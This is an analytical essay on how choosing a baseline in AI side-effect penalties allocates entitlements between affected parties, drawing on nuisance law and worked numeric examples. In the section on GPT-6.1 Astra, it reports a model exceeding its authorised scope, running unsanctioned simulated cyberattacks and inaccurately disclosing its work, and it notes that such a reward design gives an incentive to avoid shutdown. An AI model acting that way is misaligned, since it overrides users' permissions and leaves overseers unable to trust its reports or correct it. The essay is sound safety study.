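Every action in the table does zero harm when it is itself the default. Whoever chooses the default therefore seems to decide which actions count as harmful, and a hospital could clear itself by making its own practice the default. Beckers and colleagues made a similar objection to Richens and colleagues' definition of harm. If a doctor prescribes the recommended drug and the patient has a very rare and severe allergic reaction, the doctor has clearly harmed him. But the most obvious default is to prescribe that drug, so the harm relative to the default is zero.

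Richens and colleagues replied that an action always does zero harm compared with itself, but that this doesn't make it harmless. To learn what the drug did to the patient, someone should compare it with no treatment, and to learn whether the doctor neglected his duty, they should compare his conduct with the guidelines. Richens and colleagues pointed out that researchers who measure a drug's effect also have to decide whether to compare it with a placebo or another drug, and that the definition of an effect doesn't determine the choice.

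A default utility has problems of its own. Richens and colleagues gave the example of Bob, who has $1. Alice steals some money from him through his credit card, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. Bob ends up with $1, so if the default is $1, Alice has done him no harm. To count a theft of $500 as a harm of $500, the default would have to be at least $501, but the amount Bob is entitled to doesn't depend on how much Alice steals. They also objected that, with survival as the default, the definition counts treatment 1 as harming the 16% of patients who die on it but would have survived treatment 2. Doctors would normally say that treatment 1 was less effective for those patients, not that it harmed them.

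Once someone has chosen the default, however, facts about the disease and the drugs determine the figures. Richens and colleagues also proved that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between that action and the default. Compared with no treatment, treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, while treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, so both raise the survival rate by 0.3. Anyone who cares only about the survival rate can rank the treatments without choosing a default. The default matters to people who think it is worse to injure someone than to fail to help him, because it determines what counts as an injury.

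Stating a default also makes it easier to challenge. Beckers and colleagues argued that people cannot debate whether harm occurred until they are explicit about the causal structure of the case. OpenAI found something similar when working on its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company was pleasantly surprised that people working on the document could often reach consensus, especially when they wrote down the tradeoffs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete.

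Stating a default openly does not make it fair. A hospital could publish a self-serving default in clear language, and the patient's family would find no reason in either formal definition to reject it. Designers need a source for their defaults. The main candidates are the law, the user's permission and the way people have arranged the world.

### Reading preferences from the state of the world

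Amodei and colleagues had suggested that the state of the world may already reflect human preferences. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. It assumes that a person had been acting in a room for some time before the robot arrived, and infers which preferences would make the room's present state likely. An intact vase beside a busy path suggests that the person has been walking round it.

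Suppose someone who cares about the vase would leave it intact for a month with probability 0.95, and someone who doesn't care would do so with probability 0.19. Finding it intact then makes the odds that the person cares five times higher. If the vase is in a corner that nobody visits, both probabilities are close to 1 and the robot learns almost nothing. Shah and colleagues simulated a case like this, and their robot broke the vase.

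The method can also detect changes that people want. In another room, a person had been using up batteries to keep a toy train running, so the robot inferred that using batteries was acceptable. A penalty on irreversible change would discourage the robot from using them.

Some harms, such as noise, leave no physical trace. A robot that examined the consulting room at night would have no evidence that the doctor minded the noise from the confectioner's mortars. The method also assumes that one person's preferences shaped the room. In *Sturges*, a robot might find mortars worn by decades of use and a consulting room built against the kitchen wall. It could reasonably infer that one man wanted to run the mortars and the other wanted to see patients, but not which of them should give way.

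The inference is least reliable where some people had little power to change their surroundings. If a factory has discharged waste into a river for decades, the people downstream may not mind, or they may have been too poor to sue or move away, and an observer couldn't tell which from the river alone. Hale's objection to market prices applies here too, because the present state of the world most strongly reflects the wishes of people who could afford to shape it.

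### Taking defaults from the law

Law is a more explicit record of who must give way. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) proposed that AI agents should serve people loyally but refuse to act illegally on their behalf. They argued for this mainly in high-stakes settings such as government, and for a broad set of laws that includes core parts of constitutional and criminal law. In their view, AI systems can now read laws and reason about them in ordinary language, so programmers no longer need to translate a few specific rules into code, as legal scholars had tended to imagine them doing.

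Law can distinguish what people have from what they are entitled to, which the state of the world alone does not determine. A bicycle in a thief's garage is part of the present state of the world, but it still legally belongs to someone else.

Conflicts between neighbours are harder, because criminal law would not usually determine whether a confectioner may run his mortars, and nuisance law leaves much to the judge. Suppose an AI agent ran the chemical works in *Cooke v Forbes*. It might release the gas, pay for the damaged matting and claim to have followed the law, since at most a liability rule protected the matting maker. Someone who regards a nuisance as a wrong would reply that paying for the damage doesn't make the nuisance lawful.

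Many legal rules also depend on what a reasonable person would do, and an AI system may confuse that with what people usually do. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) describes an experiment by Jaeger on how ordinary people judge negligence. On a 21-point scale, participants rated someone who failed to take a precaution 4.98 points more negligent when told that 90% of people took it than when told that only 10% did. Whether the precaution was cheap or costly changed the rating by only 1.1 points, which could easily have been chance. Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care but not as the standard itself. *The Generative Reasonable Person* found that language models, like Jaeger's participants, gave common practice more weight than cost. An agent that interprets the law for itself could therefore excuse a careless practice because it is widespread.

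Unjust laws raise a different problem. The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 commanded citizens to help capture people who had escaped from slavery, and punished anyone who hid them. An agent that refused to act illegally would have refused to help hide them, and one that carried out every legal duty would have joined the search. Requiring the agent to obey only constitutional and criminal law would not have helped, because hiding them was a crime and the Constitution required their return. A designer could exempt unjust laws, but she could not rely on the law to decide which ones were unjust.

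### Permission from the user

A designer could instead rely on what the user has permitted, which can cover more than actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes an agent's authority as four sets: the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. For example, a user might let an assistant read her calendar but not infer from her appointments that she is ill.

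OpenAI's Model Spec gives instructions from the company, developers and users different levels of authority, and a model should follow the higher one when they conflict. Neither users nor developers can override a small set of hard rules, most of which are prohibitions, including rules against breaking the law or contributing to direct physical harm. Many of the other rules are defaults, OpenAI's term for how a model behaves until someone tells it otherwise. A user's instructions can change what she is entitled to expect, but these defaults are not standards for measuring harm. OpenAI says that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

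The Model Spec lists considerations for handling side effects but gives no formula. Under it, a model should minimise irreversible actions, favour reversible approaches, keep its actions in proportion to the objective and reduce bad surprises, while balancing these against other aims, such as finishing the task quickly and well. The first two considerations resemble the concerns behind relative reachability. Surprise, however, depends on what somebody expected, so the model cannot apply that consideration without some idea of what the user thought she was allowing. The October 2025 version presented control of side effects as a way to limit the impact of a model's mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). It treated harmful instructions separately, because with them empowering the user conflicts directly with preventing harm.

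No user can list everything an assistant is allowed to do. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) describes two ways to fill the gaps. Permissive closure allows anything that nobody has addressed, and prohibitive closure forbids it. The paper recommends permissive closure for simple acts such as walking or sitting, and prohibitive closure for sensitive ones such as sharing certain information about a user. Somebody therefore has to classify acts as simple or sensitive before the user has said anything about them. If a user asks an assistant to tidy her inbox, it may delete old messages under permissive closure but must ask first under prohibitive closure.

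### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of permission

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, partly because of concerns about scope. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain also cited how the model told users about its work. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a project without asking for permission and did not accurately disclose what it had and had not done.

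The same model had become less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports Jain's view that it is still hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A narrow scope protects the user from unwelcome actions but leads to more interruptions and unfinished work. All three accounts draw on a *Wall Street Journal* report. None gives a figure for how often the model exceeded its scope, so they are better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of the size of the problem.

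The UK's AI Security Institute tested an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated cybersecurity exercises. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, it completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and went ahead anyway, for instance because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. This amounts to permissive closure in a setting where most people would expect the opposite. In some tests, the model attacked simulated targets even though the instructions stated that anything not listed as in scope was out of bounds. OpenAI's standard safeguards were not in use, and the institute noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced some of its behaviour.

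A more obedient model would solve that problem, but users can still give an assistant only the permissions that are theirs to give. Suppose a confectioner authorises an assistant to run his machinery at any hour, and the assistant never exceeds its instructions. The doctor next door has not agreed to this, and he cannot instruct the assistant because he is neither a user nor a developer. If the assistant follows OpenAI's Model Spec, he has to rely on the company's general aim of preventing serious harm to other people and on its hard rules. One of those rules forbids breaking the law, so his protection may depend on whether the law entitles him to quiet.

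## Whether choosing a baseline allocates entitlements

An assistant that follows the confectioner's instructions exactly can still ruin the doctor's working day. Its designer could add an impact penalty for whatever the doctor loses. To calculate that loss, she has to decide what he would otherwise have had, and that decision can determine whether the machinery runs.

### One kitchen, several baselines

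The following example and its figures are invented for this report. An AI system runs the confectioner's kitchen. The confectioner earns 60 a day when the mortars are pounding and nothing when they are still. The doctor earns 100 a day from the consulting room when it is quiet and 30 when it is noisy. The system's reward is the confectioner's earnings minus the doctor's loss relative to the baseline, so β is 1. Any gain to the doctor counts as zero. Relative reachability and AUP don't measure a neighbour's income, but using it here makes the conflict easy to follow.

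Suppose the no-op is "mortars off". The doctor would have earned 100 and the noise leaves him with 30, so the penalty for pounding is 70. Since pounding earns only 60, the system stops. If the no-op is "carry on as before", because the machinery keeps to its routine unless the system intervenes, the doctor would have earned 30 anyway, so the penalty is 0 and the system goes on pounding.

A starting-state baseline can give either result, depending on when the designer recorded it. If she recorded it before the doctor built his room, the room earned nothing, so he is 30 better off even with the noise. If she recorded it in a quiet hour after he built it, the penalty is 70 again.

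The designer might instead work for the doctor. Suppose her system can silence the mortars, perhaps by cutting off a power supply the two buildings share, and that this would raise the doctor's earnings by 70. If inaction means "no consulting room", the confectioner would pound undisturbed and earn 60, so silencing the mortars counts as a loss of 60 to him. This calculation does not count the noise as damage.

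| Whose system | Baseline | Neighbour's earnings in the baseline | Action | Penalty | Owner's gain minus penalty | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confectioner's | No-op: mortars off | 100 | Pound | 70 | 60 − 70 = −10 | Stops |
| Confectioner's | No-op: carry on as before | 30 | Pound | 0 | 60 − 0 = 60 | Pounds |
| Confectioner's | Starting state before the room existed | 0 | Pound | 0 | 60 − 0 = 60 | Pounds |
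| Confectioner's | Starting state in a later quiet hour | 100 | Pound | 70 | 60 − 70 = −10 | Stops |
| Doctor's | No-op: no consulting room | 60 | Silence the mortars | 60 | 70 − 60 = 10 | Silences them |

The mortars, the wall and the possible incomes are the same in all four rows for the confectioner's system. Only the baseline differs, and which man has to give way depends on it. The doctor's system obtains quiet despite the penalty, because quiet is worth more to the doctor than pounding is to the confectioner, but the penalty now measures harm to the confectioner.

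If the two men could bargain at no cost, they would end up with quiet in every row, because quiet is worth 70 to the doctor and pounding is worth only 60 to the confectioner. The baseline would then affect only who pays. Where bargaining is too expensive, the baseline also determines whether the mortars run.

### Noise that leaves no trace

Pounding adds nothing to the penalty under undiscounted relative reachability, whichever of these baselines the designer chooses. The system can stop the noise at any time, so it can reach every state from a noisy room that it could reach from a quiet one. Discounting hardly changes this. Suppose the model has only two states, noise and quiet, one step apart, and reachability falls by 1% per step. Pounding then reduces the reachability of quiet by 0.01. Averaged over the two states, the penalty is 0.005 against a quiet baseline and 0 against a noisy one.

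This measure favors whoever controls the mortars' switch, even though a designer who uses it seems to have avoided taking sides. It lets the confectioner's system run the mortars indefinitely, and it lets the doctor's system stop them just as freely, since somebody could always start them again. Similarly, Calabresi and Melamed expected the stronger party to win if the state declined to choose.

The penalty rises only if the noise leads to something irreversible. If the doctor fails to hear a diseased lung and the patient dies, every state in which that patient is alive becomes unreachable, provided the designer's description of the world includes the patient.

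### Who was there first

If a designer records the starting state before the consulting room is built, they protect whoever came first. The judges in *Sturges* rejected that rule. According to Coase, they were concerned about house-building, and gave the example of a forge on a barren moor where people later built homes.

If the designer switched the system on at three in the morning, after the doctor had built his room, it would record a quiet starting state and give way to the doctor, which matches the judgment. The match is an accident of timing, because the system would not give way if she switched it on at eleven, with the mortars already running.

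English law has since become less certain about newcomers. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court decided *Coventry v Lawrence*, a dispute over noise from a stadium. New Law Journal's *Nuisance* (2014) reports that people can still complain about a noise that predates their arrival if they use their property for essentially the same purpose as occupiers did before the noise began. The court saw much more room for argument where the newcomer had built on the land or changed its use, as the doctor in *Sturges* did. Solicitors Journal's *Clearing the air* suggests that this appears to overrule the nineteenth-century concern for new development, and raises the question of how *Sturges* would be decided today. Chen, in *The Unfinished Architecture of Private Nuisance*, argues that the court left the matter unresolved and that its 2023 decision in *Fearn v Tate Gallery* made resolving it more important.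 A designer who picks a date for the starting state is therefore answering a question that English courts have not settled.

UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court brings private nuisance into the 21st century* (2014) explains that long use can give someone a right to make noise only if the noise has amounted to a nuisance for over 20 years. That is why the confectioner's long use of his mortars did not give him the right. According to Burges Salmon's *Fundamental change to law of nuisance*, the stadium could have earned such a right by holding more than 20 motocross events a year for 20 years, but the first complaints dated from only 16 years before the case. Solicitors Journal notes that relying on this rule may be risky. A defendant has to prove that he has been committing a nuisance all along, and if he can prove only 16 years of it, he has given his neighbour evidence of the nuisance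 without establishing a right to continue.

The usual inaction baselines have something like this 20-year period built in. Suppose the mortars, once started, run until somebody stops them. With an ordinary inaction baseline, a noise that the system started never becomes part of the baseline, however long it lasts. Ten days of pounding would earn the system 600 but incur 700 in penalties, so it never starts. With the stepwise baseline and no lookahead, the noise joins the baseline after a single step. The system is penalized 70 on the first day, because doing nothing would have left the room quiet, and nothing on the other nine, because doing nothing would leave the mortars running.

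A designer could choose a period in between. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) considered having the system commit to a plan for a fixed number of steps and comparing the plan with inaction over the same steps. But no fixed number of steps reproduces the English rule, because the 20 years begin only when the noise becomes a nuisance. To tell when that happened, the system would need to know how much noise the neighbour was obliged to tolerate.

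### Taking sushi and vases off a belt

Krakovna and colleagues designed two rooms, Sushi and Vase, with nearly identical belts that each carry an object towards an irreversible end. They reward the system for taking the object off the belt in Vase, but call the same action interference in Sushi.

The two cases differ because somebody wants the sushi to reach the end of the belt. The number of states within reach does not explain the difference, since eating a dish and breaking a vase both put states out of reach, and taking either object off the belt prevents the loss. Turner and colleagues made a similar assumption about what the owner wants explicit in their version of the vase example, in which a robot rescues "erroneously discarded items" from disposal. If the owner had thrown the vase away on purpose, the rescue would look much more like interference, even though the vase would otherwise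 break in the same way.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) formally defined interference in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They assumed that a system should depart from a default course of action, called the baseline policy, only to complete its task. Departing from it for any other purpose is interference. They tested for an incentive to interfere by removing the task reward and checking whether any other policy would then earn more than the baseline policy.

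The only reward left in this test was for keeping possible future tasks achievable. In their simplest example, the world passes from state 0 to state 1 by default and cannot go back, but the system can hold it in state 0. Holding it there pays if

F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

where F(0) and F(1) are the chances that the next task will be to reach state 0 or state 1, and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, the system prefers to hold the world still unless a task requiring state 1 is at least 100 times as likely as one requiring state 0. If state 0 is a dish on the belt and state 1 is an empty plate, the customer goes hungry.

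To remedy this, they compared the system with an imaginary reference agent that starts from wherever the baseline policy would have led. The system earns credit for a future task only if the reference agent could do it too. Any task that needs the uneaten dish therefore earns no credit, because by default the customer has eaten it. In the Sushi room, a system without this comparison interfered once per episode, and a system with it never did. When a neural network estimated the reward, the system interfered 0.64 times per episode without the comparison and 0.05 times with it. The comparison made no difference in the other four rooms, where there was nobody else to interfere with.

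Krakovna and colleagues proved that, in a world without chance events, a system rewarded in this way has no incentive to interfere. The proof applies to any baseline policy, so if the restaurant's default were to clear every dish off the belt, a system that left one for the customer when its task didn't require it would be interfering. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that it is often unclear how to set the baseline policy and treated the choice as outside the scope of their work.

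The definition also depends on who sets the task. If the restaurant's manager told the system to take the dish because she wanted it for herself, taking it would not be interference, whatever the customer thought.

### When doing nothing is unsafe

Krakovna and colleagues intended the baseline policy to represent what happens by default, not a safe course of action. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, instead wanted it to represent a safe policy, under which the system harms neither its environment nor itself. Doing nothing usually fits both descriptions for a cleaning robot, but a system driving along a highway would probably crash if it did nothing.

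Krakovna and colleagues had already raised this problem for the stepwise baseline. Lindner and colleagues added that inaction from the moment the system starts work can also be an unsafe baseline, for instance if the system took over from a human driver in a moving car. They suggested that experts could design a policy known to be safe, but warned that this takes time and is not always feasible. Somebody would also have to decide for whom the policy should be safe, since switching the mortars off at once suits the doctor but may spoil a half-finished batch.

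Lindner and colleagues also imagined an AI system running a chemical plant. It is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of waste it releases compared with an idle plant. Against that baseline every kilogram counts, as though the neighbours were entitled to have no waste. But a kilogram of oxygen counts as much as a kilogram of poison, so the system may prefer a reaction that releases a little toxic waste to one that releases a lot of harmless gas. Giving the penalty more weight does not help, because at some point the system shuts the plant down. They concluded that designers still have to specify how good or bad each kind of impact is. If the baseline were instead the amount of waste released last year, the neighbours would have to put up with that much waste, even if it was poisonous.

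### Which changes a system should undo

Sometimes a system ought to undo what it has done. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, a system opens the front door to go to the shops, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Closing the door and putting a rescued vase back on the belt are both offsetting, but only closing the door is desirable. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both. The system incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not reduce that penalty.

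This can be dangerous. Krakovna, who posts on LessWrong as Vika, gave the example of a car that has accelerated towards a red light with a pedestrian crossing ahead (Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*). Once the car is moving, it will hit the pedestrian if the system does nothing. The system has already incurred the penalty for accelerating, so driving on adds no further penalty, while braking may add one.

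Lindner and colleagues distinguished desirable from undesirable offsetting by whether the effect being undone is a means to the task or its purpose. A system that opens a door to get to the shops should close it afterwards, because the open door is only a means. A system that takes a vase off a belt to keep it intact should then leave it alone, because the intact vase is the purpose. In the kitchen, noise is a means of making confectionery, so switching the mortars off after the last batch is desirable. For the doctor's system, quiet is the purpose, so restarting the mortars while he still has patients would be undesirable, even if the confectioner would welcome it. Which offsetting counts as desirable therefore depends on the purpose of whoever set the task, and the doctor and the confectioner have different purposes.

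One proposed solution keeps the ordinary inaction baseline, which allows offsetting, and rewards the system for as long as the task remains done. Putting the vase back on the belt would then lose reward. Lindner and colleagues raised three difficulties:

- A reward large enough to prevent this might also lead the system to ignore other damage.
- Many tasks have no clear point at which they are done.
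- A system that keeps earning after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off.

Naiff and Goel pointed out that undoing an old change may cause severe harm, because people may since have made decisions that depend on it. Suppose the doctor's system silenced the mortars five years ago and he has built up a practice in the meantime. In the ordinary inaction baseline, the mortars are still running, so the system could reduce its penalty by starting them again. The doctor would argue that he is entitled to the quiet because he has come to rely on it, but the baseline doesn't account for that reliance.

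### Measuring a change and penalising it

A supporter of impact measures can correctly object that measuring a change does not assign anyone a right. A sound meter on the wall between the two buildings does not entitle the doctor to quiet, and nobody has to give way because a researcher reports the confectioner's impact against four baselines. As long as the measure is only a number in a report, both men can carry on as before.

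But designers usually want the number so they can change what a system does. Marklund and colleagues say that baselines in the side-effects literature constrain behaviour as well as measure impact. In the kitchen, whether the penalty stops the mortars depends on β. At 0.8, the penalty against a "mortars off" baseline is 56, less than the 60 that pounding earns, so the system pounds. It stops once β exceeds 60/70, or about 0.86. If pounding earned 80, the system would pound even with β at 1.

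The baseline therefore determines whose losses count, and β determines how much protection that person gets. With β at 1, the system can override the doctor's claim whenever pounding is worth more than the damage, much as it could under Calabresi and Melamed's liability rule, except that the doctor receives no compensation. With β at 10, the doctor is almost as safe as if he had an injunction.

The objection also gives some reason not to use the word "entitlement" at all, since neither law nor custom recognises a term in a reward function as a right. If the system keeps pounding, the doctor can still go to court, and a judge will not ask which baseline the designer used. Until a court rules, the designer's choice of baseline determines whether the system or the doctor gives way, even though neither the law nor the doctor has authorised that choice.

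Comparing actions in pairs removes the need for a baseline, but the method still determines whose losses count as harm. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* has no fixed no-op. It takes whichever of two actions does better on average and counts the people who would have done better under the other. Suppose we treat the doctor and the confectioner as a population of two. Their earnings average 50 in quiet and 45 with the mortars running, so quiet does better. The confectioner loses 60 from quiet, which makes the harm rate one half and the average harm 30. The doctor's loss of 70 from pounding doesn't count as harm, because pounding does worse on average. With only two men, comparing average earnings amounts to applying Coase's own standard, the total value of production.

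### Whether inaction is a plain fact

Designers of impact measures also defend the inaction baseline as a statement about causes. A reader of Vika's post asked whether a measure should consider how good or bad the baseline is, since in the red-light example someone dies by default. Vika replied that a baseline shows what happens by default, not what should happen. It is meant to leave out effects the system did not cause, because penalising those would encourage the system to interfere. If nobody deploys the system and someone dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the system's impact.

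This account works well for the sushi. The customer would have eaten it whether or not the system existed, and establishing that takes no theory of rights. The account is less helpful in the kitchen, where more than one statement about inaction can be true. If the confectioner had never bought the system, he would have run the mortars himself, and the doctor would have earned 30. If somebody switches the system off now, the mortars stop, and the doctor earns 100. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, in which nobody turned the AI on, gives 30, while Krakovna and colleagues' no-op, which amounts to switching it off for one step, gives 100. Both figures are causal facts, but causation gives the designer no reason to prefer one to the other. She could also change the second figure to 30 by wiring the mortars to keep running when the system is off.

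Turner and colleagues acknowledged in their 2019 paper that each baseline implies a different assumption about how the environment comes to suit the correct goal. Under the starting-state baseline, it already suits the goal when the system arrives. Under the inaction baseline, processes already under way make it suit the goal. Under the stepwise baseline, those processes also respond to what the system does, as people would. But in Coase's example, the confectioner arranged the kitchen and the doctor arranged the consulting room, and the two arrangements conflict.

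In the discussion of Vika's post, Turner suggested training a simpler policy to supply the baseline, which would help encode "what should happen normally". Such a baseline is no longer a purely causal fact, and it is open to Kelley's objection that "normal" has more than one meaning.

The law does not excuse inaction in general either. A press summary of the stadium case, the UK Supreme Court's *Coventry and others (Respondents) v Lawrence and another (Appellants)* (2014), defines a nuisance as an act or a failure to act, "not otherwise authorised", that interferes with someone's reasonable enjoyment of her land. A confectioner can therefore commit a nuisance by failing to switch off a machine. The stepwise baseline would not penalise him, because not acting incurs no penalty under it, as Tong and colleagues noted when they adopted it.

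### Counting gains as well as losses

AUP might seem more even-handed because it penalises changes in both directions. If a gain to the doctor counts as much as a loss, the measure does not treat him as the victim. The table applies both rules to his earnings in the kitchen example.

| Baseline | Losses only: penalty for pounding | Losses only: penalty for stopping | Absolute difference: penalty for pounding | Absolute difference: penalty for stopping |
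|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op: mortars off | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| No-op: carry on as before | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Starting state before the room existed | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Starting state in a later quiet hour | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

Each baseline still favours either noise or quiet when the measure uses absolute differences, which count gains and losses alike. In the second and third rows, the bias is stronger than when only losses count. For example, a system with the "carry on as before" baseline can stop the mortars without penalty if only losses count, but with absolute differences it receives a penalty of 70, because the doctor would be better off than in the baseline.

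Turner and colleagues count gains because of the risk that a system avoids shutdown. That reason does not apply to a neighbour's income, and counting gains there can discourage useful changes. Lindner and colleagues noted that an impact penalty would discourage a system from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it found a way to do so at no cost while doing its other work. In the kitchen, suppose trade is so slow one day that running the mortars would lose the confectioner 20. With absolute differences and "carry on as before" as the baseline, the system would still run them, because giving the doctor a quiet day would incur a penalty of 70.

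## Whether the AI system alone should bear the cost

Whichever baseline the designer of the kitchen system chooses, her penalty changes only what the system does. It gives the doctor no incentive to build his consulting room at the other end of the garden. A smoke tax on a factory likewise leaves the neighbours' choices alone.

### A smoke tax that wastes $50

Coase tested the tax on a hypothetical factory that opens in a district with clean air. Its smoke does $100 of damage a year, so the government taxes the owner $100 a year while the smoke continues. A device that prevents the smoke costs $90 a year to run, so the owner installs it and saves $10. But suppose the neighbours could have avoided the damage for $40 a year, by moving away or taking precautions. The tax then wastes $50 a year by leading the owner to spend $90 when $40 would have been enough.

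Coase considered two repairs. The government could also tax the neighbours on the cost their presence imposes on the factory. If they stayed, they would owe the $90 the owner spends on the device, so they would rather spend $40 to avoid the smoke. Or the government could tax the owner on the fall in the total value of production, which is only $40 if the neighbours respond sensibly. He would pay that rather than install the device. Coase could not imagine how anyone would collect the data for this second tax, which would require "detailed knowledge of individual preferences".

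A tax that exactly matches the damage also affects who moves in. Each newcomer increases the harm done by a given amount of smoke, and so raises the tax, but has no reason to consider what this costs the factory. Coase thought there might be too much smoke and too few people nearby without the tax, but too little smoke and too many people with it.

The same can happen with an AI system. Suppose one directs delivery robots through a courtyard where residents keep their bicycles, and the robots do £100 of damage a year by knocking bicycles over. A detour would cost the operator £90 a year. The residents could prevent the damage by moving the bicycle rack to the far wall, which would cost them £40 a year in extra walking. If the designer sets the penalty equal to the damage, the system takes the detour. The residents then have no reason to move the rack, and more of them may start leaving bicycles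 in the robots' old path.

The designer could cut the penalty to £40 only if she knew that the rack could be moved and how much the residents would mind. A measure that compares states of the courtyard doesn't include either fact.

### Reasons to charge only the system

A designer can reply that she can add a penalty to the system's reward function but has no such control over the residents. If they are never going to move the rack, the detour is the cheapest remedy available, and nobody could have saved the £50. This is a good reason to start with the system, but a less convincing reason to consider only the system, because the operator could ask the residents about moving the rack.

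The system may also be able to avoid the damage more cheaply than anyone else. Calabresi and Melamed thought that, on efficiency grounds, the law should put the cost on whoever can do so. Software can plan a detour almost instantly, whereas forty residents would have to learn that the robots were coming and agree on a new place for the rack. If the detour cost £30, the penalty would produce the cheapest solution. When nobody knows who can avoid the damage most cheaply, they suggested charging the side that could more easily correct a mistake by striking a deal. One operator can approach forty residents fairly easily, but the residents would struggle to pay off an operator because each would hope that the others would pay.

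Someone who accepts all of Coase's figures may still object that people should not have to make way for machines. The residents were using the courtyard first, and nobody asked them about the robots. The objection becomes stronger as the number of machines grows. If twenty operators each correctly find that the residents could adapt for £40 a year, the residents pay £800 a year for other people's deliveries.

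This claim gives the residents an entitlement to the courtyard as they have arranged it, however easily they could rearrange it. It may well be sound, and an argument from efficiency alone cannot refute it. Besides efficiency, Calabresi and Melamed counted the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice as reasons for assigning an entitlement.

But any burden on the system ultimately falls on its owner or the people it serves. If the robots carry medicine to housebound patients, the detour delays the medicine. Calabresi and Melamed imagined a factory that pollutes a wealthy part of town by burning cheap coal, employs many low-paid workers and sells mainly to the poor. Stopping the pollution might be efficient, but the workers and customers could lose badly. Preferring people to machines doesn't settle a case like this, because either choice could harm people.

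### Prices, vetoes and compensation

A designer who sides with the residents still has to decide how to protect them. Calabresi and Melamed distinguish who holds an entitlement from how it is protected, which gives four possible rules for a polluter, Taney, and his neighbour, Marshall. The last column of the table gives each rule's nearest equivalent for an AI system.

| Holder | Protection | Rule for the pollution | Equivalent for an AI system |
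|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall | Property rule | Taney may pollute only if Marshall agrees | A hard constraint that the affected person can lift |
| Marshall | Liability rule | Taney may pollute if he pays for the damage | A penalty equal to the damage, with the money going to the affected person |
| Taney | Property rule | Taney may pollute unless Marshall buys him out | No penalty |
| Taney | Liability rule | Marshall may stop Taney if he compensates him | A stop button that the affected person can press for a fee |

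Legal writers had overlooked the last of these rules. An Arizona court applied something close to it in 1972, when it made a cattle feedlot move away from a new retirement community but required the community's developer to pay for the move.

Real constraints and penalties do not fit the table perfectly. Residents usually cannot lift a hard constraint. If a designer forbids her robots to touch bicycles, they will leave a bicycle where it is even when its owner wants it moved. Such a constraint is closer to what Calabresi and Melamed call an inalienable entitlement, which the holder may not sell.

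An ordinary penalty, like the one in the kitchen example, does not compensate the injured person. Coase made the same point about the smoke tax, which economists tended to treat as equivalent to compensation even though nobody proposed giving the proceeds to the neighbours. If an urgent delivery is worth £150, the robots will go through the courtyard and do their £100 of damage. The designer's formula subtracts 100 from the reward, but the residents still have to pay for the repairs to their bicycles.

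Fennell (2007), in *Property and Half-Torts*, notes that the law can separate deterring injurers from compensating victims, an idea she traces to Calabresi's work on accidents. An impact penalty deters the AI system but doesn't compensate the people it affects. One advantage is that residents who expect no compensation have a reason to move the rack if the robots still come through. In Coase's railway example, by contrast, farmers who could claim for burnt crops went back to planting beside the line.

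Calabresi and Melamed also considered why the law does not just charge a thief the value of what he steals. A court can only estimate what the object was worth to its owner, and a thief's willingness to pay that estimate does not show that he values the object more than the owner does. Charging him only the estimate would also turn every property rule into a liability rule. The law therefore adds a punishment to deter people from taking things they could have asked to buy. It treats drivers differently because a driver cannot know whom he might hit and so cannot negotiate with that person beforehand.

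The same distinction applies to AI systems. An assistant that is about to delete a colleague's file knows whose file it is, so it can ask the owner. A penalty for deletion would let it delete the file without asking whenever the task was valuable enough. A robot on a crowded pavement can't ask everyone it might bump into, so a penalty for collisions is easier to defend.

Fennell thinks the entitlements of polluter and neighbour are less symmetrical than Coase's followers suppose. A factory that is allowed to make smoke has no right to have it reach the neighbour's washing, since the wind may change or the neighbour may bring the washing in. If the law forbids the smoke, the factory has no similar way out, because the state can force it to comply. Likewise, an operator with permission to drive through the courtyard has no right to have the bicycles stay in the way. The residents may move them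 without asking, whereas a system under a hard constraint cannot avoid the burden so easily.

### Two systems charged for the same smoke

In *Bryant v Lefever*, a new wall made a neighbour's chimneys smoke, and Coase thought that both men should count the smoke as a cost. Suppose that an AI system manages each house. One decides whether to keep the wall, the other decides whether to light the fires, and the smoke does £40 of damage, the sum the jury awarded. Each designer compares her system's effects with those of its inaction. Because the smoke needs both the wall and the fires, each system incurs a £40 penalty, so the same damage is counted twice even if neither designer intends this.

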